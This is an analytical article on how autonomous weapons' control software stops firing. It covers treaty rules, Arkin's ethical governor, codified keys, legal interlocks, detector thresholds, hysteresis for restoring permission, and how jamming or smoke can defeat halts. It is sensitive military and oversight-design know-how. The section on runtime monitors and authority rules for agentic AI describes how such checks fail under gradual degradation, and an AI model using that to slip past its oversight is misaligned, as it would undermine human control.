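| Article 57 | Binding on states that have joined the protocol | Attackers must cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | The duty begins when the problem "becomes apparent" |
| Directive 3000.09, stop-or-ask rule (2023) | American policy | A weapon that can't keep within its limits must stop or obtain an operator's input | "Sufficient confidence" that it will |
| Directive 3000.09, human judgment rule | American policy | Human judgement over the use of force; no stop | Not applicable |
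| ICRC position | Proposal | Users can intervene and deactivate the weapon, or it neutralises itself | "Timely" intervention; an "effective" mechanism |
| China's 2022 paper | Proposal | A ban on weapons with five features, including that nobody can terminate them | People can suspend acceptable weapons "at any time" |
| Experts' elements (July 2026 draft) | Basis for further drafting | Human judgement and control, through four measures | "Adequately predictable and reliable" targeting functions |

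The last column has no times in seconds or failure rates. The Pentagon's directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no figures.

Governments have agreed on numerical limits for simpler weapons. The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and cites the treaties on them as a model. A 1907 convention required unanchored naval contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. The 1996 protocol on landmines, under the same convention that governs the Geneva talks, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

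A similar rule for a gun might require it to fire its last shot within half a second of a stop command, and to fail to stop no more than once in a thousand commands. The Phalanx could still fire 25 to 38 rounds in that half second. A single time limit would not suit both guns and loitering munitions well, since half a second is a long time for a gun but almost nothing for a munition that circles for half an hour. Governments could instead require manufacturers to declare a stopping time and a failure rate for each weapon, which would at least give testers figures to check.

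## How are engagement rules and halt conditions written into control software?

Testers can measure how quickly and reliably a weapon stops only if its software specifies exactly when it should stop. Programmers can store a limit, such as a boundary or an end time. They can also let the crew enter if-then rules, or build a separate component that checks each attack the main software proposes and can block it. One weapon may use all three methods, and for each one someone has to decide what happens when the software is missing information it needs.

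### Stored limits

The simplest halt condition compares a measurement with a stored value. For example, the software might check the clock and withhold fire after three o'clock, or check the target's position and withhold fire outside a boundary. Limits on target type work the same way, because the object's size, speed and radar signature must fall within the ranges stored for an approved target. The software stores a list of positions and a distance to keep from each to protect places such as hospitals.

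For each limit, someone must decide what the software measures. Suppose a drone is 800 metres from the imaginary gun, and a village lies two kilometres out on the same bearing. Software that checks only the drone's position allows the shot, although rounds that miss may fly on towards the village. Checking the line of fire instead protects the village but leaves the base open to every drone approaching from that direction.

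An officer can check a list of coordinates and hours without understanding the program, but these lists go out of date. The commander wanted to protect a convoy, but the technician had stored a restriction that ended at three o'clock, so at one minute past three the gun was free to fire across the north road whether or not the convoy had passed.

### If-then rules set by the crew

An if-then rule joins several tests to an action. Crews of American warships with the Aegis combat system enter such rules, called doctrine statements, in advance. Each statement describes a kind of track by features such as identity, speed and height, and specifies what the system should do when a track matches.

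Many American ships without Aegis carry the Ship Self-Defense System. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, an undated training text, less than a minute passes between a ship detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. The system merges detections from the ship's radars, electronic-warfare receiver and identification equipment into a single track for each object, ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them. It then either displays "recommend engage" to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the missile or launches decoys by itself. The crew chooses the mode, but the conditions that trigger a response are the same in both.

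The imaginary gun might have a rule to fire if an object is a small drone, is within one kilometre, is flying towards the fence and doesn't answer the base's identification signal. Another rule might be to hold fire if the object is over the north road. A drone over the road could match both, so the software needs a fixed way to settle the conflict. If the newest rule takes priority, a technician who adds a fire rule can cancel an earlier hold without noticing. Thirty rules make 435 pairs, which is too many for most crews to check by eye. A safer convention is to let any matching hold rule override all matching fire rules.

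### A separate component with a veto

If the software that proposes an attack also applies the limits, one bug can affect both. A separate checker tests each proposed attack against its own rules and either passes it on or blocks it. The checker doesn't have to find targets, so it can be much smaller than the main program. Engineers can examine it line by line even if the main program is a neural network whose decisions they can't trace.

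American companies already build something similar into the software for the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft, which will fly alongside crewed jets. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, describes monitors that keep the main software within limits that engineers have validated. If necessary, the monitors switch the aircraft to a fallback mode or hand control back to a person. These are general safeguards, and the article doesn't describe one that blocks individual shots.

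The same programme gives a practical reason to keep the rules separate. In April 2026, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy programs during a three-hour flight. Halt conditions written into one of those programs would have stopped applying when the aircraft switched to the next, but a separate checker could have stayed in place throughout.

### Arkin's ethical governor

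Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known checker for weapons. A three-year, $300,000 grant from the U.S. Army Research Office funded his work, *Communications of the ACM* reported. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin called the part that can veto an action an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe speeds.

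The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. When that software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into a list of assertions, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds the list on every cycle, so a change in the facts can change the result.

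The governor then tests these assertions against stored constraints, each of which is either a prohibition or an obligation. Each constraint includes its origin, a human-readable description, a flag showing whether it is active, and a logical form that a computer can evaluate. For instance, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when "the software has identified the target" and "the target is close to a cultural landmark" are both true. The laws of war go into a long-term store, and the rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term one.

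Let λ be the software's certainty about what the target is, and τ the threshold that people set before the mission. Let *F*₁ to *F*ₘ be the active prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the active obligations. An attack can go forward only if

λ ≥ τ, and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*ₘ), and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or … or *O*ₙ)

The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies. Even when nothing forbids the attack, the governor blocks it unless an obligation applies, meaning an instruction that the robot *must* attack such targets. This is stricter than weapons tight, which permits an attack once the target is identified as hostile.

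The strictness also removes discretion. Under rules of engagement, soldiers often may attack but don't have to, so they can let a target go for a reason nobody wrote down. For the robot to fire at all, somebody has to rewrite that "may" as "must". After that, only the listed prohibitions, the certainty threshold and a check on damage can stop it from firing.

To check for collateral damage, the software takes the most effective weapon for the target and searches the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected death and destruction. If the damage is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. A table sets how much collateral damage is allowed at each of five levels of military necessity. It allows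 none at the lowest level, low damage at level two, medium damage at levels three and four, and high damage at level five. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

The team tested the governor in a simulator, on an uncrewed aircraft armed with missiles and bombs. They set the main software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside a permitted attack zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported which prohibition applied.

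In another scenario, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and an obligation to attack convoys applied. The search rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments and found one that would damage neither. The governor allowed the aircraft to drop a bomb from there, although anyone in the taxi might have died.

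The program applied its rules correctly to the facts the simulator supplied. The scenarios didn't test whether a real aircraft could recognise a funeral or a taxi, and the team listed accurate identification as a major assumption. The cemetery result also depended on the location. If the soldiers had held the same funeral in an open field, the prohibition on cultural property would not have applied, and the governor might have allowed the attack.

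### Codified keys

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected that the governor only restrains attacks that other software has already proposed. He called it a bottleneck at a stage where speed matters, and warned that badly chosen constraints could block lawful attacks too. He also objected that the governor can't learn, which is true, but Arkin's wider design included another component meant to adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical action.

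In Musandu's alternative, the target's characteristics work like a key in a lock. Each time the weapon senses a target, it generates a time-stamped record called a codified key. The record includes whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, whether it is active or neutralised, what the sensors detected, how much fuel and ammunition the weapon has left, and what else is nearby. The key then triggers one of 14 switching rules. Some start an attack, and one has the system invite a human operator to carry out the attack. At least seven deal with stopping, or with what happens to an earlier decision when a new key arrives.

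| Rule | When it applies | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The laws of war or rules of engagement rule out the attack | Does not attack |
| Target surrendered | The target complies with a demand to surrender | Keeps tracking, does not attack |
| Mistaken abort | New data show that the target is not what it seemed | Breaks off an attack in progress |
| Impossible abort | The key contains errors, or a component has failed | Does not start the attack |
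| Cessation of hostilities | A ceasefire timetable takes effect | Stops, in conjunction with a command centre |
| By-pass | A new key arrives | Notes it but carries on with the earlier decision |
| Override | A new key arrives | Cancels the earlier action if it is unfinished, then waits for another key |

Musandu's example of a mistaken abort is a missile on its way to a man planting a roadside bomb, who turns out to be a toddler playing marbles. Separate rules like these record why the weapon stopped, which affects what it should do next. A weapon should keep watching someone who has surrendered, but if its camera has failed it may not be able to. Musandu gives no test for choosing between by-pass and override, however, and that choice determines whether the missile turns away from the child. (His override comes from new data. A person's command to stop is a separate matter.)

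If one key triggers several rules, the software treats this as a "key clash", cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for the next key. This is sensible when one rule calls for an attack and another forbids it, but two rules that both call for an attack also clash. A drone that matched a pre-programmed target and had also just attacked the base would trigger two attack rules, so the gun would do nothing, and it would do nothing again if the next key was the same.

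Musandu also wrote that a weapon may use unsupervised learning (learning without human-labelled examples) only to restrain or inspect attacks. That is hard to reconcile with another of his rules, which has a weapon attack a target after learning by observation that it is hostile. He published the scheme without an implementation, so nobody knows how often keys would clash in practice.

### Rules of engagement as legal instruments

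*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a legal and technical framework for AI agents of every kind, including military ones. An officer would write a mission plan in the usual format, then pair paragraphs of it with clauses that a computer can execute. Each clause would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. When a senior officer approved the plan, a cryptographic signature would lock its text and tie it to that officer.

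A component called a legal interlock would test each act against the clauses before the system carried it out. It is mainly software, unlike the switch on the imaginary gun's mount, but some clauses would run on a dedicated chip. The interlock would return one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a named person, or forward to another computer that has the necessary information. For certain kinds of attack, the plan could require separate "allow" verdicts from a commander's interlock and a legal officer's.

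The proposal's logic resembles Arkin's, and its main addition is a record of which version of which rule produced each verdict and who approved it. The same clause with the same input always gives the same answer, so an investigator could rerun the decision later. A successful rerun would prove that the software had followed the clause, but the clause might still have been bad.

With such a system, the commander at the imaginary base could have extended the convoy order by signing an amendment, and the gun would have received the new end time directly. This works only if a busy commander uses the system instead of the radio.

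Blycha and colleagues leave autonomous weapons to a later paper and have not yet reported results from their simulations. Their military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone keeps applying the clauses stored on board if it loses its link, and it loses its authority to act when it reaches the limits set in the plan. As evidence that rules outside an AI model can control its behaviour, they cite tests by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino at Flinders University in Australia, who scored about 12,600 responses and found that a layer of fixed rules improved the performance of all four models. But the models were advising public servants, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino excluded systems that act by themselves from their recommendations.

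### Four halt conditions for the imaginary gun

The imaginary gun could use these four conditions:

- **Road:** hold fire if the barrel points between 350 and 10 degrees and the convoy leader has not yet reported the road clear.
- **Aircraft:** hold fire if a friendly aircraft is within 500 metres of the line of fire.
- **Identity:** hold fire if the software is less than 95 per cent confident that the object is a hostile drone.
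- **Permission:** hold fire if more than eight hours have passed since the commander last renewed permission to shoot.

The road condition now depends on the convoy's progress, so a late convoy no longer causes a problem. In the table, "true" means the condition for holding fire applies. The drone is in range in every case.

| Situation | Road | Aircraft | Identity | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
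| Hostile drone from the east | False | False | False | False | May fire |
| Hostile drone over the road, convoy still there | True | False | False | False | Hold |
| Object that may be a large bird | False | False | True | False | Hold |
| Helicopter taking off, permission out of date | False | True | False | True | Hold |
| Aircraft receiver broken | False | Unknown | False | False | Depends on the default |
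| Aircraft receiver broken, convoy on the road | True | Unknown | False | False | Hold |

If each condition can only be true or false, four conditions give 16 combinations, and the gun may fire in just one of them. When the helicopter takes off, two conditions apply at once. The gun has to keep holding fire after the helicopter leaves, because nobody has renewed its permission to fire.

### When an input is unknown

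The software may lack the information it needs to evaluate any of these conditions. The convoy leader's radio may go silent, or the receiver that picks up signals from friendly aircraft may break. In these cases, the software can at least record the condition as unknown. A false sensor reading reported with high confidence causes different problems.

An unknown input doesn't always matter. If the convoy is under the line of fire, the gun must hold whether or not a helicopter is nearby. But if the aircraft condition is unknown and the other three are false, the rule doesn't determine whether the gun should hold. Four conditions with three possible values make 81 combinations. In 65 of them at least one condition is true, so the gun holds, and in one they are all false. In the other 15, no condition is true and at least one is unknown, so the result depends on a default.

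If programmers don't choose what the software does when data is missing, the way they word a rule determines it by accident. Suppose the software stores a missing distance as "not a number", a special value for which most programming languages treat every greater-than or less-than comparison as false. Two rules that an officer would think meant the same thing then produce different results. Under "hold if the nearest friendly aircraft is closer than 500 metres", the comparison is false, so the gun may fire. Under "fire only if the nearest friendly aircraft is at least 500 metres away", the comparison is also false, so the gun holds.

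The ethical governor would have a similar problem if it treated any assertion missing from its list as false, as simple logic programs often do. It would block an attack when it lacked a fact needed to meet an obligation, but it would permit one if it lacked the fact that would trigger a prohibition. For example, the rule on cultural property would not protect a shrine that nobody had marked on the map.

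Air defence commanders already choose a default for one kind of unknown, the unidentified object, when they set weapons tight or weapons free. They can change that default as the danger changes, which is harder if a programmer has written it into the code.

No single default is best in all conditions. Suppose helicopters spend 15 minutes a day near the gun's line of fire, so the chance that one is there at any moment is about one in a hundred. If a burst would bring down a helicopter with four people aboard, firing without aircraft data would kill 0.04 people on average. If each drone that gets through kills 0.2 people on average, holding fire would kill more. During a medical evacuation, with helicopters near the line of fire half the time, firing would kill two people on average, and holding fire would be much better. The numbers are invented and the calculation ignores the law, but a commander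 who sets the default has to make some judgement of this kind.

The software can also refer the question to a person, as it would under an "escalate" verdict. But the imaginary gun's operator can't answer twenty questions before a swarm arrives, so the programmer still needs a default for unanswered ones. Holding fire is a reasonable default for the road condition, because the operator can radio the convoy. The choice is harder for the aircraft condition, because a broken receiver could keep the gun from firing for hours.

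### "Excessive" and "hostile intent"

The gun's four conditions use bearings, distances, percentages and hours. Other rules depend on things that no sensor can measure directly. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians, and rules of engagement often allow force in response to "hostile intent".

To judge whether harm would be excessive, an attacker has to compare it with the military advantage of the attack. The two have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying a convoy depends on where it is going and what else the commander is planning. Arkin's table still depends on human judgment, because someone has to give the target a level from one to five and decide what counts as low damage. The program can't check whether that level is right. His team rated the military necessity of the targets in their scenarios at level two, which they called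 relatively low, but described it as moderate when they explained the convoy attack. If "moderate" meant level three, the table would have allowed medium damage instead of low.

Hostile intent is just as difficult, because a small drone circling the base could follow the same path whether it is looking for a target, filming for a news channel or lost.

Programmers have encoded some complicated law. Blycha and colleagues recount that in 1986 Sergot and Kowalski expressed the British Nationality Act 1981, including its exceptions, as a logic program. But they also cite Australian commentators who think that only rules that spell out exactly what to do are easy to encode, and that a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. Arkin told Robohub that the logic need not be deep, because so much is explicit. That fits a ban on attacking hospitals, but not a ban on excessive harm,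 which calls for judgement.

Supporters of these systems can reply that the software doesn't have to apply the vague words at all. Musandu leaves military necessity and the overall proportionality of an operation to the people who deploy the weapon. Blycha and colleagues leave the judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and the software then enforces their decisions as narrower limits. The attacks that the software permits only have to be a subset of the lawful ones, so the weapon will sometimes hold fire when it could lawfully have shot.

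This reply works better for rules that stop an attack than for rules that start one. "Hold fire if anyone is within 200 metres of where the wreckage would fall" is a crude substitute for a judgement about excessive harm, but most of its mistakes only prevent the gun from firing. "Treat any drone that crosses the fence as hostile" is just as crude, and could cause the gun to shoot down a lost survey drone. Blycha and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their system. They let a person or an AI model assess a vaguely worded clause while the system is running, but a machine-learning component can only make the verdict stricter. It could stop the gun if it detected what might be a crowd below, but it could never permit fire that another rule forbade.

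The reply becomes weaker as the weapon runs for longer or covers more ground, because whether *P* lies inside *L* depends on the surroundings. Suppose the commander sees an empty field at 6:00 a.m. and judges that the gun can safely shoot down drones over it. If a market opens there at 11:30, the gun remains free to fire, because none of the four conditions covers markets. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a clause written in advance can omit something that later matters, and that the software then places no limit on it.

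A shorter permission period would reduce the danger. Under the eight-hour limit, the gun could keep firing over the market until 2 p.m. If the commander had to renew permission every two hours, it would expire at noon, half an hour after the market opened.

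## How does a detection stop the weapon, and what lets it start again?

The imaginary gun could fire over a market because none of its halt conditions covered people on the ground. Suppose the programmers add a condition that holds fire if a person is standing where rounds or wreckage could land. The gun now needs a camera, a program that finds people in the images, a minimum confidence score at which a detection stops the gun, and a rule for starting again once the person has left.

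### From sensor to trigger

The camera takes ten pictures a second. A detector, which is a program trained to find objects in images, draws a box around each possible person and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software compares the highest score with a threshold that someone chose in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the halt condition becomes true and firing is removed from the permission state, which is the set of actions the software may take at a given moment without new human input. The software therefore opens the firing circuit, but the gun can still search, track and aim.

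Other halts follow the same path but start from different measurements.

| What happens | What the software compares | What the weapon may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks into the danger area | The detector's score with a threshold | Fire in that direction |
| A friendly aircraft sends its position | Its distance from the line of fire with 500 metres | Fire near the aircraft |
| The barrel swings towards a clinic | The line of fire with a stored position | Fire on that bearing |
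| A loitering munition loses its satellite position fix | The seconds since the last good fix with a limit | Attack, though it may still fly and search |

In the last case, the munition may not have detected anything dangerous. But it can no longer determine its distance from the hospital on its list, so the check that protects the hospital has stopped working.

### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold makes the software classify some bushes as people and halt the gun needlessly, while a high one makes it miss some people, so the gun keeps firing with someone underneath. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better detector or sensor can reduce both.

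Off-the-shelf detectors trade missed objects against false alarms very differently. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports that in one set-up, 92.6 per cent of Grounding DINO's detections were correct, but it found only 2.3 per cent of the objects in the pictures. Another detector, OWLv2, raised 2.2 false alarms for every true detection. Grounding DINO would almost never halt the gun needlessly, but it would also miss nearly all the objects that should halt it.

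Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose a way for the users of a driverless car to choose the balance openly, and it carries over to the gun. Let *p* be the probability that a box really contains a person, and λ the number of needless halts people would accept to avoid one missed halt. Halting costs 1 − *p* on average and carrying on costs λ*p*, so the gun should halt when

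*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

The software should need far less confidence to stop the gun than to fire it. If a commander would accept 99 needless halts to avoid one missed halt, the gun should stop when the probability that a halt is needed reaches 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, the existing rule that the gun fires only at 95 per cent confidence that a drone is hostile implies that a wrong shot is 19 times as bad as letting a drone through.

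The formula works only with true probabilities, and a detector's raw scores are not probabilities. Their meaning also changes with the light. Taylor and colleagues used clear-day street scenes to set a threshold that should have missed no more than 20 per cent of objects, but at night it missed 28 to 36 per cent. Lowering the threshold brought misses back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms in each picture. Even one false alarm per picture inside the danger area would keep the gun from ever firing.

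### What detectors miss

Most of the recent evidence on finding people from the air comes from work on search-and-rescue drones. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) altered two collections of daylight search-and-rescue photographs to imitate smoke, dust, rain, floodwater, camera shake and failing light. It set the thresholds of three detectors on clear pictures and left them unchanged, as a crew in the field would have to. In one collection, rain reduced the detectors' recall, the share of people they find, by at most 11 per cent. When the light fell to about a twentieth of its original level, roughly a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either collection. In the test on 300 real night photographs, 2 of 759 people were detected.

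A detector that misses a person in the dark gives the same output as one pointed at an empty field. The software can apply a default when an input is known to be missing, but here it receives a confident "no person" and continues to allow the gun to fire. A separate check could measure the brightness of each picture and mark dark ones as unknown. That would catch nightfall but not every condition that hides people. One of the detectors found 39 per cent of people through smoke but only 6 per cent through dust, at nearly the same image contrast.

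Stillness and clothing may matter as much as light, and a wounded soldier is likely to be both still and in camouflage. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed a motionless volunteer from a drone and checked whether the person was among the detector's 16 strongest candidates in each picture. In earth-coloured clothing, filmed from 60 metres up, the person was among them in 0 to 7.5 per cent of samples. In a bright vest, filmed from 90 metres, the same person was among them in up to 100 per cent. The footage covers one site, and the volunteer's pose and cover changed along with the clothes, so the cause of the difference isn't certain.

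Better equipment can improve detection. When Venkat and Anjali sent the 16 candidates to a larger model on the ground, recall on mountain search pictures rose from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. They also describe an earlier experiment by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, whose drone combined thermal images to see through leaves and found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alarm. That drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre a second, over people who stayed still. A gun has less time to detect people, and a weapon that relies on a distant computer can't use it when an enemy jams the link.

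A threshold set at one location also may not work as intended at another. In the same study, a standard detector whose threshold was meant to give a fixed number of false alarms gave 1.7 to 3.4 times as many at new locations. A good score in clear weather doesn't identify the safest detector either. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026), the detector with the best clear-weather score was the only one of three to miss the requirement in a particular mix of fog and darkness. Using one detector's results to predict where another would fail raised the prediction error from about 1 per cent to 34.5 per cent, so a new detector needs its own weather tests.

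There is less public evidence from military settings. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga and Nijskens (2026) tried civilian detectors on pictures of partly hidden military vehicles and concluded that the detectors still need training on military images, few of which are public. The Australian Army Research Centre noted that nobody had yet shown that computer vision reduces error in military decisions, and began experiments to test whether it does.

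The gun's main job is to tell hostile drones from harmless objects, which is harder when they look alike. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three AI models that could interpret images in simulated games where they had to intercept hostile drones among birds and civilian drones. They engaged a bird at most once in 240 games. Each model engaged civilian drones dozens of times or more, because the hostile and civilian drones were both quadcopters. A rule that halts fire when the gun detects a bird would therefore be fairly dependable, but a rule for the base's own survey drone would need something better than a camera, such as an identification signal.

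### Wounds and surrender

To recognise that someone is out of the fight, a detector has to find the person and then interpret what they are doing. Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, built a system to help battlefield medics and tested it on drone footage of cadets acting out injuries. It correctly identified which of six actions they were performing 71.4 per cent of the time from video alone, and 85.7 per cent with body-worn sensors added. An enemy soldier won't be wearing those sensors, so the lower figure is the one that applies to a weapon. Nearly all the study's figures, including these two, are whole sevenths, so the test may have used as few as seven clips. The system also counted crawling as an uninjured action, although a soldier with a leg wound may crawl.

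High scores for gesture recognition need the same scrutiny. In 2021 Liu and Szirányi reported more than 99 per cent accuracy for a drone that recognises ten rescue gestures. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, pointed out that all the pictures showed the same six people and had been divided at random between training and testing. The program could therefore score well by learning how those six people move, but a weapon would have to recognise gestures made by people who were not in its training pictures.

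Even a system that detects gestures perfectly would have to interpret them. In *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a set of hand signals for commanding rescue robots, raised hands mean "I need help". Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, argued that robots will struggle to recognise surrender because their sensors give them a poor model of the world and because the signals depend on context. Better detectors help more with the first problem than with the second. None of these experiments tested surrender itself, which would require people who had never encountered the system, in battlefield smoke and darkness, using whatever gesture came to mind.

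Protected people could instead carry something a machine can detect easily. *A next-generation protective emblem* proposes markings for medics and other non-combatants that autonomous systems could detect at several frequencies, even in smoke or darkness. These would suit an ambulance crew with time to prepare, but would do little for a soldier who decides to surrender halfway across a field.

### Thirty rounds in 0.4 seconds

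Suppose the detector does work, and a person walks into the danger area while the gun is firing. The next picture arrives up to 0.1 seconds later. The detector takes 0.1 seconds to analyse it, the software takes 0.05 seconds to open the firing circuit, and the gun takes 0.15 seconds to stop. The total delay is up to 0.4 seconds. At the Phalanx's higher rate of 75 rounds a second, the gun fires up to 30 more rounds in that time, in addition to those already in the air.

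Programmers can reduce needless halts by having the weapon stop only after the detector has detected a person in several pictures in a row. Requiring three pictures instead of one would delay the halt by 0.2 seconds, during which the weapon would fire 15 more rounds. It would also cause more missed halts, since a detector that finds a person in half of all pictures finds them in three given pictures in a row only one time in eight.

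Halting on a single picture is safer but makes false alarms frequent. A detector that wrongly reports a person once in a thousand pictures will halt the gun about every 100 seconds. How sensitive the halt can be therefore depends on how the gun restarts. False halts hardly matter if the gun resumes half a second later. But if each halt is a latched stop, which stays in force after its cause has gone until someone deliberately resets it, the operator will constantly have to reset the gun and may learn to do so without looking.

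### Why permission should return slowly

The simplest restart rule reverses the halt rule, so the gun may fire again when the score falls below the threshold. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argued against this rule in an August 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Oktenli describes a loitering munition that has lost its data link and its satellite position while smoke obscures its view. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Under the simple rule, one clean position update or a brief return of the link then restores full permission, although the rest of the evidence is still bad.

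Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately," because withdrawing permission too early usually loses a few seconds, while restoring it too early can kill someone. This reasoning fits a munition that can circle and wait better than it fits a gun facing a drone 25 seconds from the fence, and Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive weapon needs a different recovery rule.

A restart rule that mirrors the halt rule also makes permission to fire switch rapidly on and off, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Suppose the gun's threshold is 0.30 and a half-hidden person scores 0.31, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.29 in successive pictures. The gun halts, resumes, halts and resumes within half a second. If it can reacquire the drone almost instantly, it fires seven or eight rounds each time it resumes, although the person has not moved.

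Engineers prevent this in heating systems by using two settings, a method called hysteresis. A thermostat might switch the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that small changes around either figure don't keep switching it. The gun could similarly halt at a score of 0.30 and count a picture as clear only when the score falls below 0.10. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for online retail systems, applies a similar rule to AI programs. It cuts a program's authority immediately when trust in the program falls, then restores that authority one level at a time to keep it from switching rapidly back and forth.

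Oktenli would leave the exact numbers to each programme but require every programme to follow a four-part process:

1. List the evidence that each action needs. The gun might need only a working radar to track a drone, but a usable picture, a correct heading and the commander's current permission to fire at it. Lawyers and operators would review this list before anyone used the weapon.
2. Write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. A mandatory failure takes effect at once. Recovery requires good evidence that lasts, agreement from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.
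3. Tie the restored permission to the evidence behind it. If the gun regains permission to fire at drone 15 and the radar then switches to drone 16, the old permission lapses. A new software version or a new position fix would have the same effect.
4. Attack the recovery rule in trials. Testers would jam and deceive the sensors while plotting the permission state over time, to see whether it returns too early or starts to flicker.

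The third part prevents something a waiting period alone would allow, which is that a gun could wait for good evidence about one drone and then use the resulting permission to fire at another.

In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, from June 2026, Oktenli proposed that a weapon also pause before any irreversible action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive within a fixed time. The Phalanx's automatic mode differs in that it continues the attack if the operator does nothing.

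### Five clear frames

Now suppose smoke covers the gun's camera while a person is still in the danger area, and the detector wrongly reports "clear" in 10 per cent of frames. If one clear frame restores permission, the gun will regain it after about a second on average. If the rule demands five clear frames in a row, the chance that any given five are all wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

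or 1 in 100,000. That sounds safer than it is, because a camera taking ten frames a second starts a new set of five with every frame. A false run of five would still turn up about once every three hours on average. For a person who crosses the field in a minute, that is good protection.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one frame makes a mistake in the next no more likely. Smoke doesn't behave that way. A thick patch that hides a person in one frame will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later. Suppose the detector is still wrong in 10 per cent of frames overall, but after one wrong frame the next is also wrong 90 per cent of the time. The chance that five given frames are all wrong becomes

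0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.066

or about 1 in 15. To get back to 1 in 100,000, the rule would have to demand 89 clear frames, which take nearly nine seconds. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers about 350 metres in that time, more than a third of the gun's range.

Deliberate interference is worse than smoke because the enemy can choose when it starts and stops. Oktenli warns that short bursts can require fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, and that an enemy could use them to influence when the weapon may fire. No fixed number of frames is safe against an enemy who controls the sensor's output in all of them.

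Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than waiting longer. A thermal camera or a ground radar may still work in smoke that blinds an ordinary camera. If each sensor gives a false run of five 6.6 per cent of the time, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will do so at once about 0.4 per cent of the time. Adding a second identical camera to the same mount would give almost no benefit, since the same smoke would cover both.

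### When conditions worsen slowly

Shrinking permission at once also depends on what the software treats as a failure. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule much like Oktenli's for AI programs in general. The rule combined trust, stability and risk into one score and used it to give the program one of six levels of authority. If the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step, the rule cut the program's authority immediately, and the program needed three good readings in a row to move up one level. They compared this with a symmetric rule that waited for three readings before lowering or raising authority.

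When conditions collapsed suddenly, the fast-cutting rule left the program with too much authority for 0.8 steps out of the 20 before recovery began, compared with about 10 for the symmetric rule. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the fast-cutting rule left too much authority in place for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, while the symmetric rule stayed at about 10. Except in 4 of the 100 runs of the 5-step decline, the score never fell far enough in a single step to trigger a cut, so the program's authority stayed the same however low the score fell.

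The simulation used invented signals and no weapon, but the flaw is in the rule itself. The detectors in *AegisBench* stopped finding people at dusk, when light fades gradually. A gun that halted only when its image suddenly got worse could therefore keep its permission to fire all evening. The remedy is to check image quality itself as well as changes in it, for example by withdrawing permission whenever brightness falls below a fixed minimum. Shihab and colleagues suggest a combined rule of this kind but haven't tested it.

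During recovery from a sudden failure, more than half of the fast-cutting rule's increases came while the trust score was still below 0.60, a threshold the team had chosen for the evaluation. Three good readings in a row showed that the combined score had risen far enough for the next level, but parts of it might not have recovered.

### Jamming and false surrender

If a weapon stops when its sensor data is unreliable, an enemy can try to exploit this by interfering with the sensors. For example, an enemy might jam the gun's sensors continuously and fly drones into the base while the gun holds fire until the data is clear.

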